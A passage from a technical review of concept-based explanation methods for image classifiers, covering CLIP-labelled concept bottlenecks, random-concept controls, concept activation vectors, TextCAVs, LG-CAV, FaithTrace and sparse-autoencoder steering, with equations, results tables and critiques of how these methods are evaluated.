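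The number m can be much smaller than d, because the features of trained networks tend to lie close to a low-dimensional surface. If the surface is curved, a linear layer may not recover the features, but a more flexible one could. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) derives a bound without the subspace assumption. With K random concepts, the expected squared error in reproducing a logit w · z is at most λ(1 − K/d)‖w‖², where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls linearly as K grows and reaches zero at K = d.

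Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random concepts on CIFAR-100 with a CLIP ResNet-50 backbone. They drew the projection from the backbone's features to the concepts at random, froze it, and trained only the final layer. Accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts from Broden, GPT-3 or ConceptNet (a database of everyday knowledge) were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, bird photographs and synthetic shapes.

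The named concepts in these bottlenecks may still have been meaningful. The experiment only shows that accuracy can't tell us whether they were.

A control with random concepts has also exposed faulty tests of other concept-based explanations. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) examines methods that find unnamed directions in a classifier's features and assign each one an importance. Researchers test such an explanation by checking how well they can reproduce the classifier's output from it. Kumar and Ahuja compared a perfect explanation, made from the classifier's own final-layer weights, with one made of random directions and random importances.

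One earlier test trains a small network to rebuild the features from the concepts. The top prediction then matched the classifier's on 9% of images for the perfect explanation and on 97.6% for the random one. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the network with a different loss, the match rate was about 6% for both. Their own measure, SURF, uses a fixed weighted sum instead of a trained network, and it gave 100% for the perfect explanation and 1.3% for the random one.

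SURF also shows why the top prediction alone is a weak test. With the right directions but random importances, the top prediction still matched on 97.5% of images, even though the class probabilities were badly wrong. SURF can leave out the learned final layer because it tests explanations of an existing classifier, whereas in a concept bottleneck that layer is part of the model.

### Which of CLIP's errors the bottleneck learns

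Accuracy can't show whether the concepts are right, so the projection has to be tested separately. Some of CLIP's labels will be wrong, and Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for when a wrong label does lasting damage.

Take a single concept. Let c be its true label for an image and c̃ the label from CLIP, so that the error is δ = c̃ − c. The projection computes the score w · z. With a squared loss, training on CLIP's labels ends at weights w̃ where the gradient is zero:

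E[(w̃ · z − c̃)z] = 0

Here E stands for the average over images. At the same weights, the gradient of the loss with the true labels is

E[(w̃ · z − c)z] = E[(w̃ · z − c̃)z] + E[(c̃ − c)z] = E[δz]

Training has already brought the first term to zero. If E[δz] is also zero, w̃ is the best choice for the true labels too. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the same result, up to a constant factor, for a broader family of losses that includes the usual one for yes/no labels. They call a projection faithful when it is optimal for the true labels, so their term refers to concept correctness rather than model faithfulness.

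CLIP's errors are therefore harmless if they average out against every feature of the backbone. Suppose the backbone has two independent features. F is 1 for images with orange scales and −1 for the rest, and A is 1 for images with an aquarium and −1 for the rest. Each value occurs half the time. The true label for "orange scales" is F. Now compare two labellers whose errors are equally large:

- The first adds 1.5 or −1.5 to each label by the toss of a coin. Its errors have an average product of 0 with both features, so with enough images the projection learns the correct score, F.
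- The second adds 1.5A, which raises the label for every aquarium and lowers it everywhere else. The average product of δ and A is 1.5, and the projection learns F + 1.5A.

The second projection scores an empty aquarium at −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and a goldfish in a plain bowl at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. More training images would not correct these scores. The final layer may still predict "goldfish" accurately if most goldfish in the data appear in aquariums.

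The condition depends on the backbone as well as on CLIP. If none of the backbone's features responds to aquariums, even indirectly, the projection can't learn the aquarium error. Similarly, if the backbone can't detect writing, the projection usually won't learn the mistakes CLIP makes because of writing in the image. With a backbone from the CLIP family, the projection is more likely to learn CLIP's errors, because the backbone's features probably contain whatever caused them.

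The condition is also stricter than necessary. If a labeller flips 25% of all yes/no labels at random, the average error is −0.25 on images that show the concept and +0.25 on images that don't. This error correlates with any feature that tracks the concept, so the gradient is not zero. But the effect is mild, because the best prediction becomes 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for the others, instead of 1 and 0, and the score still separates them.

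### A test with known concepts

To test the effect of surrogate labels, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects that each have one shape, one colour and one texture, such as a red striped square. Because they knew every image's true concepts, they could test each projection with two final layers, the usual trained one and an oracle that applies the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes. The oracle can't adapt to faulty scores, so it fails if the score called "striped" measures something else.

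The labels came from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO. DINOv3 is a successor to DINO, used here with a text encoder. Grounding DINO is an object detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. For comparison, the researchers also trained a projection on true labels after flipping 25% of them at random.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with trained final layer | Accuracy with oracle |
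|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained final layer was almost perfect in every case, even with Grounding DINO's labels, where the oracle scored barely above the 0.03 expected from guessing. Random flips did almost no harm, although a quarter of the labels were wrong.

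Grounding DINO's high concept accuracy is misleading because the detector often missed concepts that were present. Each image shows only three of the concepts, so a projection that nearly always predicts "absent" gets most labels right but gives the oracle little information. CLIP and DINOv3 have concept accuracy close to 0.5, but the oracle does far better than guessing. Their scores may often rank the concepts correctly even though the cut-off between "present" and "absent" is in the wrong place.

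These results don't show how bad the labels would be on photographs. All three labellers learnt mainly from natural images, which are very different from geometric shapes on a white background. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failure to this difference, although it did label "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. Its row in the table also comes from a different training procedure, VLG-CBM's, so the labels may not be the only cause. On bird photographs with human labels, the errors of all three labellers did correlate with the backbone's features, but they report no oracle test there.

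Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labellers by the average correlation between their errors and the individual features, where lower is better. On Elements, the average is 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO therefore ranks first, even though it has by far the worst oracle result.

One reason may be that a correlation ignores the size of the errors. Another is that it considers one feature at a time, whereas the projection combines all of them. With a squared loss, the wrong labels change the learned weights by

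E[zzᵀ]⁻¹E[δz]

which is what a regression of the error on all the features would give. The size of that regression's predictions would measure the damage more directly. Either calculation needs true labels for at least some images, and a researcher who has those can also check the concept scores themselves.

Human labels don't solve the problem if they come from different images. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the projection on correctly labelled abstract patterns, its concept accuracy was 0.98 on similar patterns but 0.77 on the Elements objects. The oracle reached 0.21, while the trained final layer again reached 1.00.

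This kind of failure is easier to predict. The researchers trained a classifier to use image features to distinguish the two sets of images, which requires no concept labels for the new images. Across pairs of four Elements datasets, concept accuracy fell more when the sets were easier to distinguish, with a correlation above 0.9. The correlation was above 0.85 for Broden and a bird dataset, but two datasets yield only four pairs.

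Predicting concepts correctly doesn't prevent leakage. A projection trained on true labels for the right images made no concept errors on Elements, but by a standard measure of leakage, the trained final layer still used information beyond the concepts.

### Scores that follow the class instead of the concept

In photographs, the object's class is a likely source of systematic error in CLIP's concept labels. If CLIP associates foxes with tails, it may give "tail" a high score for every fox, even when the tail is out of the picture. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) call this concept hallucination in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*.

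To measure it, they chose pairs of classes and a concept that belongs only to the first class in each pair. They compared CLIP's average score for the concept on three groups of images: the first class with the concept visible, the first class without it, and the second class. The failure rate is how often the first class got a higher average score without the concept than with it. A score unrelated to the concept would fail about half the time. The table gives CLIP scores multiplied by 100.

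| Dataset | First class, concept visible | First class, concept not visible | Second class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (architectural styles) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On ImageNet, CLIP's score for a concept rose by only 0.17 when the concept was visible, but by 4.36 when the image belonged to the class that normally has it. A bottleneck is likely to learn this error. For example, a backbone trained to classify animals has features that respond strongly to foxes, and CLIP's error on "tail" correlates with those features, so the projection labeled "tail" would learn to score foxes.

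Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge a confound in the test. Photographs that leave a part out of view are more often close-ups, which may raise CLIP's scores for other reasons, so the framing could explain some of the failures. Erasing the tail from a photograph and scoring it again would isolate the tail's effect, provided the editing left no traces.

Their fix, CHILI, splits a CLIP score into the part that comes from the concept's location and the part that comes from its surroundings. It works on CLIP's vision transformers, where most of the score can be written as a sum of contributions from each attention head at each image patch. Each head's contributions form a map, which CHILI smooths and compares with outlines of the concept in annotated images. It gives large weights to heads whose maps overlap well with the outlines. The bottleneck then uses the weighted sum, called the object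 score, in place of the full CLIP score.

CHILI improves CLIP's concept scores only slightly. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured how well each score separates images that visibly contain a concept from images of the same class that don't. The AUROC rose from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI, from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB and from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, where 0.5 is chance. The repaired scores are still poor concept labels. CHILI also needs outlines of the concepts, although the main reason for using CLIP was to avoid such annotation.

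Using the object score lowered the bottleneck's accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset, for example from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet. Kazmierczak and colleagues present this as a limited loss in exchange for a more interpretable model. Bottlenecks with random concepts can also be accurate, so high accuracy is not evidence that the concepts improved.

### VLG-CBM: labels from an object detector

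Srivastava and colleagues try to fix both the labels and the leakage. Their method, VLG-CBM, replaces CLIP's scores with Grounding DINO's detections. A language model lists concepts for each class, and the detector searches each training image for the concepts listed for its class. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a box for it with a confidence above 0.15. The method drops concepts that the detector never finds, which should remove phrases that no image can show, such as "loud music". Some training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept.

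To reduce leakage, Srivastava and colleagues limit the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. Random concepts need many weights to rebuild the original features, so a low limit should reduce accuracy more with random concepts than with meaningful ones. The table shows accuracy (%) with a limit of five.

| Backbone | Dataset | Random concepts | Label-free bottleneck | VLG-CBM |
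|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CUB | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-18 trained on CUB | CUB | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

VLG-CBM was the most accurate in every row, and under the five-concept limit random concepts usually scored far lower. The exception is the last row, where the backbone had already been trained on the same bird species. There, random concepts beat the label-free bottleneck by 15 points and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM. The backbone probably separates the species so well that a few arbitrary combinations of its features are enough to identify them. The limit therefore reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out.

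The limit more clearly benefits the explanations. Bottlenecks often use many concepts per class but show the user only the top five. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class on CUB, 49% of the label-free bottleneck's predictions changed, as did 81% and 98% for two other bottlenecks that use CLIP. For these models, a list of five concepts often leaves out what decided the prediction. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, as expected, since it already used five concepts per class on average.

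The detector's labels are better on photographs than on Elements. Compared with human labels on CUB, Grounding DINO found 97% of the concepts that were present, but 28% of its positive labels were wrong. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these false positives have little effect, which would be true if they were unrelated to the backbone's features. However, the correlations that Schmalwasser and colleagues found on bird photographs suggest that the errors are related to those features.

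VLG-CBM's labels have another problem, because the detector searches each image only for the concepts on the list for that image's class. If the language model lists "orange scales" for goldfish but not for clownfish, every clownfish gets the label "absent", whatever its colour. The label then partly encodes the class, and the projection can reduce its error by learning to recognise goldfish. A concept score that tracks the class in this way would help the model reach high accuracy with only five concepts.

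Srivastava and colleagues show examples in which the highest-scoring images fit the concept's name, but a model that scored "orange scales" by recognizing goldfish would also pass this check. A better test would use images of orange fish from classes whose concept lists omit "orange scales".

VLG-CBM's concepts can also hide a background shortcut. On CUB, VLG-CBM was almost as accurate as the original classifier (75.8% against 76.7%). On Waterbirds, which shows the same kinds of birds in front of new backgrounds, both models dropped to 69.8%. The editing used to change the backgrounds may explain some of the drop. But if the backbone does rely on backgrounds, that information can reach the final layer only through scores named after beaks, wings and plumage, so the explanation will list parts of the bird instead of the background.

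## Testing a classifier along directions taken from text

A concept bottleneck gives the classifier a new head, so its explanations describe a new model. Another group of methods leaves the classifier unchanged and moves its features. If a small step towards "orange scales" in feature space raises the goldfish logit, the classifier's head responds to that direction, but the result is about orange scales only if the direction represents them.

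### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues introduced the standard version of this test, which takes its directions from example images. To test a zebra classifier for stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the target model, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of features. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector v perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

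The directional derivative measures how fast the class logit changes as the features z start to move along v:

S = lim [g_c(z + εv) − g_c(z)] / ε = ∇g_c(z) · v, as ε → 0

Here g_c(z) is the logit of class c, and the gradient ∇g_c(z) gives the logit's rate of change with respect to each feature. Kim and colleagues give each class a TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs"), the share of its images for which S is positive. Even random pictures produce a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Using this test on widely used ImageNet classifiers, they found that dog sleds were linked to huskies and aprons to women.

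If the head is linear, the gradient is the weight vector w_c for every image, and S is w_c · v. A TCAV score computed on the final features can then only be 0 or 1, and it ignores the size of S. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that CAVs become more stable as the number of examples grows, but that TCAV scores mostly don't. When S is close to zero, a tiny change in v can flip the sign of S.

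### Directions that move more than one concept

A CAV gets its name from the example images, but it may also represent other things. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on versions of Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. One class was "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. When all colours and shapes were equally likely to appear together, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also had a high score.

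The second model correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red, and that the score was high because the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar. This is plausible but not certain, since a model could use red as extra evidence without making mistakes. Recolouring the red triangles and measuring the change in the logit would show whether this model used red.

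The result also depends on the layer. In a ResNet-50, stripes appeared to raise the tiger and leopard logits at a late layer but not at earlier ones, although the CAVs identified striped images with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested.

Even a CAV that detects its concept perfectly can point in the wrong direction. Suppose feature P is the amount of orange in a photograph plus its brightness, and feature Q is the brightness alone. A linear classifier can recover the amount of orange exactly from P − Q, so the CAV is (1, −1). But adding orange without changing the brightness changes only P, so the features move along (1, 0). Now suppose a class has the logit −Q because its members usually appear in dark photographs. A step along the CAV raises this logit, although adding orange has no effect on it.

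*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) identifies this weakness and proposes "pattern-based" vectors, which model how the concept changes the features instead of how best to detect it. These vectors deal with distractors such as brightness, but the paper leaves for future work the problem of separating concepts that usually occur together.

### TextCAVs: a direction from a phrase

A CAV needs example images for every concept. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) replaces these images with CLIP's text vector for the concept. The method trains two linear maps, r from CLIP's space to the target model's features and h in the opposite direction. Part of the training loss trains each map to predict one model's image features from the other's. The rest is a cycle loss, which penalizes the difference between a vector and the result of passing it through both maps.

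Only the cycle loss trains on text, because the target model has no text features to compare with. A phrase can have a low cycle loss even if r maps it to the wrong place, as long as h maps it back.

After training, the vector for phrase t is r(T(t)), where T(t) is CLIP's text vector. With a linear head, the sensitivity of class c is

S = w_c · r(T(t))

This formula uses no images, so a researcher can type in a phrase and immediately get its score for every class. But the scores describe each class in general and can't explain why the model misclassified a particular photograph.

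A map trained largely on images may not work as well on text. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that CLIP's image and text vectors lie in two separate cones, and subtracts the average vector of each kind to compensate. If the gap between the cones were the same for every phrase, it would add the same constant to all the scores for a class. The phrases would keep their ranking, but a positive score would no longer reliably mean that the concept supports the class.

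Nicolson and colleagues ranked phrases from a language model for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The top phrases for "bullfrog" included "green frog", "toad" and "snapping turtle", and those for "bucket" included "diaper pail" and "watering can". They take this as a sign that the explanations are reliable, because every phrase is related to its class. But most of these phrases name similar animals or objects, not visual features. Turtles could rank highly for "bullfrog" because they look a little like frogs, or because both appear in ponds and the classifier relies on the water.

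Better evidence comes from tests with a known answer that didn't depend on CLIP. In a competition to find trojans, which are faults someone has deliberately planted in a model, TextCAVs came third overall, and its users identified all four secret trojans. TextCAVs also exposed a bias that the researchers had planted in a chest X-ray classifier.

Odd phrases are hard to interpret when the correct answer isn't known. Nicolson and colleagues list three possible causes: the classifier may use unexpected features, the map between the models may be imperfect, or the gradient may be noisy. Only the first would be a finding about the classifier itself.

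### LG-CAV: a direction that imitates CLIP's scores

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, train a separate vector for each concept instead of using one map for all phrases. They choose 1,000 probe images, half with the highest CLIP scores for the concept and half with the lowest. Training then adjusts v to minimise the average over these images of

[cos(v, f(x)) − s̃(x, t)]²

where s̃(x, t) is the CLIP score after rescaling. The rescaling is necessary because CLIP scores and cosines in the target model's feature space have different averages and spreads. Huang and colleagues shift and stretch the CLIP scores to match the distribution of cosines between pairs of images in the target model. They also average CLIP's text vectors over many prompts and give more weight to probe images that have a stable similarity to labelled examples of the concept.

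The test used 468 concepts from Broden, with human labels. Each concept had ten positive and ten negative training images, and the remaining images served as the test set. The table shows how accurately (%) the vectors separated images with the concept from images without it. Guessing would give about 50%. OA-TCAV is an earlier method that trains CAVs on adversarial examples.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
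|---|---|---|---|
| Original CAV | 68.9 | 71.3 | 65.4 |
| Text-To-Concept | 70.0 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| OA-TCAV | 72.6 | 73.2 | 67.8 |
| LG-CAV without its three additions | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.2 |
| LG-CAV with rescaling | 74.9 | 74.2 | 69.0 |
| Full LG-CAV | 77.5 | 76.5 | 70.5 |

The labels are independent of CLIP, so this is good evidence that CLIP's scores improve the vectors when labelled images are scarce. It doesn't show how well text works alone, because LG-CAV also trained on the 20 labelled images in this test. Without the rescaling, imitating CLIP made the vectors worse than ordinary CAVs. Newer encoders helped a little. For ResNet-18, replacing OpenAI's CLIP with EVA-CLIP raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.9%.

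*Concept activation vectors* (2025) interprets a CAV's accuracy as a measure of how far the network has encoded the concept. With so few examples, the accuracy also depends heavily on the training method. CAV accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 76.5% in the table, even though every row used the same ResNet-50. A concept that the network encodes may still have no effect on its predictions.

Huang and colleagues try to measure the connection to predictions with "concept-to-class accuracy". They use a language model to find concepts and classes with similar names, then take the cosine between the concept's vector and the gradient of the class logit. For ResNet-50, the average rose from 7.2 with ordinary CAVs to about 26 with LG-CAV, on a scale where 100 means the directions are identical. This measure assumes that a classifier should use concepts that resemble the class name. But DEXTER's results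 suggested that one classifier hardly uses the sled to recognize the class "dog sled", in which case a correct vector for "sled" should score low.

In another test, CLIP picked the 50 images that best matched each concept. For ResNet-50, 77% of these were among the 100 images that LG-CAV scored highest, compared with about 5% for random vectors. This shows only that LG-CAV imitates CLIP well. Like a concept bottleneck, it can also learn CLIP's mistakes.

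#### Correcting a model with the vectors

Huang and colleagues also use the vectors to improve classifiers, aiming to make them rely less on spurious features. They pair each class with a concept and retrain only the final layer, giving more weight to training images that match the concept's vector. For the full ImageNet dataset, they describe each class as "a photo of class k, not k′", where k′ is the class the model most often confuses with k.

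Accuracy rose for all nine classifiers, by at most 0.68 percentage points. ResNet-50 improved from 76.13% to 76.47%. Training its final layer to imitate CLIP's predictions, without any concepts, gave 76.27%. The gains varied little between runs, so they are probably real.

It is less clear that they come from the concepts. CLIP often ignores how words relate to each other, so "a tabby cat, not a tiger cat" may match both kinds of cat. The weights also differ very little, since an image whose cosine with the vector is 0.1 higher gets only about 11% more weight. Repeating the training with the weights shuffled among the images of each class would show whether the concepts matter. A classifier can also become more accurate without depending less on backgrounds, so the claim about spurious features needs a test on images with changed backgrounds.

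### FaithTrace

FaithTrace, which Yamauchi and colleagues published in May 2026, applies the directional derivative to individual predictions. It starts with the same affine aligner as Text-To-Concept, h(z) = Wz + b. They fit the aligner on 20% of ImageNet's training images, with CLIP's ViT-B/16 as the encoder.

For each phrase, FaithTrace finds the direction in the target model's feature space that most quickly increases the cosine s between the translated features and the text. This text-induced direction is the gradient of s with respect to z:

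v_t(x) = Wᵀ(t̂ − s ĥ) / ‖Wz + b‖

Here t̂ is the text vector and ĥ is the translated feature vector, both scaled to length 1. Making a vector longer doesn't change its cosine with the text, so the bracket removes the part of t̂ that points along ĥ. Multiplying by Wᵀ turns the remainder into a direction in the target model's space. FaithTrace scales this direction to length 1, written v̂, and computes the influence score

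I = ∇g_c(z) · v̂

which is the rate at which the logit of the predicted class rises along the direction. The direction depends on the photograph, so the ranking of phrases can differ between two images of the same class even if the head is linear.

FaithTrace builds its list of about 130 candidate phrases the same way TEXTER does. The instructions call for phrases about backgrounds as well as parts of the object. FaithTrace returns the phrases with the highest positive influence scores.

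#### What the influence score measures

A small example shows how the score behaves. Suppose a goldfish classifier has three features, for orange scales, an aquarium and a white bowl. Its goldfish logit is the orange-scales feature plus three times the aquarium feature, so the bowl has no effect. Suppose also that the aligner reproduces the features exactly and each phrase matches one feature. A photograph of a goldfish in a white bowl has features (1, 0, 1), so its logit is 1.

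| Phrase | Text-induced direction | Influence score |
|---|---|---|
| "glass aquarium" | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| "orange scales" | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 0.71 |
| "white bowl" | (−0.71, 0, 0.71) | −0.71 |

FaithTrace would explain the prediction with the phrase "glass aquarium", although the photograph doesn't contain one and the whole logit comes from the orange scales. This is because FaithTrace's score measures what would raise the logit, not what produced it. TEXTER avoids this error by multiplying each neuron's gradient by its activation, so an inactive aquarium neuron contributes nothing. In FaithTrace, only the candidate list connects the phrases to the photograph, and most of that list comes from the class name.

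The score for "white bowl" is also misleading. It is negative even though the bowl has no effect on the logit, because moving the features towards the bowl turns them away from orange scales, which lowers the logit. A negative score therefore doesn't show that the classifier treats a concept as evidence against the class.

### Results on ImageNet

Yamauchi and colleagues tested FaithTrace on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 200 classes. All the methods chose from the same candidate lists. The table shows how often the top phrase had a negative influence score, meaning that a small step in its direction lowered the logit of the predicted class.

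| Target model | Random phrase | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
| ViT | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace is guaranteed to lead on this test because it chooses the phrase with the highest influence score, which is also what the test measures. Its top phrase can have a negative score only if every phrase on the list does. The 3.6% for ResNet-50 is therefore the share of predictions for which no phrase on the list had a positive score.

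The results for the earlier methods are more informative, since neither maximises this score. On four of the models, TEXTER's phrases pointed against the class less often than Text-To-Concept's, which supports its strategy of first selecting neurons that contribute to the prediction. On DINO ViT-S/8, TEXTER did worse than Text-To-Concept, and most of its top phrases had negative scores. But most of its synthetic images for this model had passed the earlier check on their predicted class, so the problem may be in how it translates the images into phrases.

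Random phrases had negative scores in 62–86% of cases, even though the candidate lists contain only phrases generated for the predicted class. Some may be irrelevant, like the white bowl. The gap between CLIP's image and text vectors could also contribute, because it adds the same shift, from the image cone towards the text cone, to every text-induced direction. If that shift lowers the logit, it makes all the scores more negative. Subtracting the average text vector and rerunning the test would show how much of the 39% for Text-To-Concept comes from this effect.

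#### Insertion and deletion curves

The second test uses larger steps, from 1% to 32% of the length of the feature vector. Insertion moves the features along the text-induced direction and measures the rise in confidence, while deletion moves them the opposite way and measures the fall. Confidence here is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the margin between the predicted class and the highest-scoring other class. The table gives the sum of the changes over six step sizes, averaged over images and each method's top three phrases.

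| Target model and test | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.048 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, insertion | −0.073 | −0.083 | −0.074 | 0.110 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, deletion | 0.132 | 0.129 | 0.130 | 0.397 |

These curves are only slightly more independent. With a linear head, a step of length α changes the logit by exactly α times the influence score, so larger steps add no information about that logit. The curves do add information about the rival classes. A phrase such as "feathers" might raise the logits of every bird and so hardly change the margin. FaithTrace still came first, so its phrases do more than raise the logits of all similar classes equally.

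Text-To-Concept was no better than random phrases on either model in the table, apart from a negligible lead in deletion on ResNet-50. On DINO ViT-S/8, TEXTER was no better than random phrases either. All the changes for ResNet-50 were small, probably because the model was already confident about most of the photographs. On 100 photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, FaithTrace's insertion sum was 0.138.

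Deletion scores need a baseline because random phrases also got positive scores, even though most of those phrases had negative influence scores. This may be because almost any large disturbance of the features lowers the model's confidence in its prediction.

### Features that no step can reach

Every text-induced direction is Wᵀ multiplied by some vector, so it can only change features that the aligner uses. In the ladybird example, the aligner ignored the number of spots, so no phrase could change that feature. FaithTrace would return whichever phrase scored best by changing colour.

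Even with a perfect fit, all possible phrases together can reach at most a quarter of the dimensions of the feature space, because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features and the embedding of CLIP's ViT-B/16 has 512 dimensions. A researcher can calculate, without using any text, what share of the class gradient's squared length lies in the part that phrases can reach. In the ladybird example, it is 10%. A low share would suggest that the top phrase is only the best match among the directions that phrases can reach.

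Scaling every direction to length 1 also hides a sign that a direction can be unreliable. If the aligner barely responds to the features behind a phrase, the original direction is very short and may consist mostly of fitting errors, but after scaling it is as long as any other.

Within the reachable space, a direction can change features other than the one it is named for. The aligner combines features to best predict CLIP's vector. With the features P and Q above, it would also recover orange from P − Q, so the direction for "orange" would again lower brightness. TextCAVs is less prone to this because its map r predicts the target model's features from CLIP's vector. However, r would include in "orange" any feature that accompanies orange in the training images and CLIP doesn't encode separately.

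FaithTrace can also give wrong results when features are correlated. In the earlier example of a horse classifier that relied on a camera's noise pattern, the aligner had learnt to translate the pattern as "horse". A step towards "horse" would strengthen the noise pattern and raise the logit, so the test would confirm a concept that the classifier can't detect.

### Checking the directions with pictures

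Yamauchi and colleagues examined what their directions represent by moving a photograph's features far along one direction, then optimising an image to produce the resulting features. The images for "vibrant blue plumage" and "sandy-colored plumage" showed the right colours and feather-like structures, and those for "perched on rock" showed rock-like textures.

This check provides evidence about concept correctness, and it is more independent than the scores because only the target model evaluates the synthetic image. But there are few published examples, and a viewer who has read "perched on rock" will look for rock. Asking people to match unlabelled images to phrases would remove that bias. The images also can't separate the effects of concepts that change together. If the direction for "vibrant blue plumage" strengthens feathers as well as the colour blue, either could be raising the logit.

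### What an independent test would need

A test of model faithfulness should change the photograph itself, without using the aligner. In one FaithTrace example, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", and most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands. Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background caused the error. But a step towards wetlands could raise the heron logit for almost any photograph, just as "glass aquarium" scored highest for the goldfish in a bowl. Replacing the background behind the jay would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the heron logit should fall, and by more than it does after an edit of similar size that leaves the habitat unchanged.

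Using classifiers whose evidence is known would also help. Kim and colleagues tested TCAV this way with captioned photographs, and its scores closely matched how much each network relied on the picture. Researchers could test FaithTrace the same way, with phrases for both the object and the caption among the candidates.

A less demanding option is to keep the directional derivative but take the directions from human-labelled images. FaithTrace would choose a phrase as usual, and we could then check whether the logit still rises along a CAV for the same concept. CAVs have their own problems with entanglement, but they don't depend on the aligner, so they wouldn't share its blind spots. Broden already has labelled images for hundreds of concepts, though few are as specific as "orange mottled plumage", which FaithTrace returned for a brambling.

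Yamauchi and colleagues tested FaithTrace only on ImageNet classes, and the aligner was also trained on ImageNet photographs. FaithTrace may fail on other classes, because CLIP may represent the relevant concepts poorly and the aligner may not have seen similar images. High influence scores would not rule out such a failure, because FaithTrace always returns the highest-scoring phrases it can find.

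## Steering models built on CLIP, class by class

Some vision models use CLIP's own image encoder, so a researcher can steer them without the aligner that text-induced directions require in other classifiers. But CLIP's features may still lack a concept, and a unit or direction may have the wrong name. Steering can test the name. If a unit stands for snow, raising its activation should make the model respond as if the image contained more snow.

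### Fitting a sparse autoencoder to CLIP

Single coordinates of CLIP's features tend to mix concepts, so researchers fit a sparse autoencoder before steering. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Sparse Steering*, do this for x, the vector that summarises the whole image in the last layer of CLIP's image encoder:

c = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̃ = W_dec c + b

The vector c contains the activations of 3,072 units. TopK keeps the largest activations (64 for ViT-B/32) and sets the rest to zero. Training uses no labels or text. It adjusts both matrices and the offset b to bring the reconstruction x̃ as close as possible to x.

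Each unit's column in W_dec is a direction in CLIP's feature space. A researcher amplifies a unit by multiplying its activation by a number above 1, and suppresses it by multiplying the activation by 0. Both changes move the features along that unit's direction.

The units come without names, so someone has to name them by looking at what activates them. In an autoencoder fitted to the bird dataset CUB-200, unit 511 responded most strongly to several species of gull with grey upper parts and white underparts. It could represent the plumage or gulls in general. Amplifying it would probably raise the scores of gull species in either case, so steering alone can't show which name is right. Testing the unit on photographs of other birds with the same plumage would help more.

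### Amplifying every active unit

Visual Sparse Steering multiplies all the active units by the same factor γ, rather than picking units by name. It computes how much this changes the reconstruction, adds λ times that change to the original features, and rescales the result to the original features' length. CLIP then classifies the image as usual. The table shows zero-shot accuracy (%) for CLIP's ViT-B/32, including variants that replace the features with their reconstruction.

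| Features used | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP features | 61.1 | 51.8 | 56.6 |
| Reconstruction in every layer | 58.0 | 47.5 | 30.6 |
| Reconstruction in the last layer | 58.2 | 48.1 | 36.3 |
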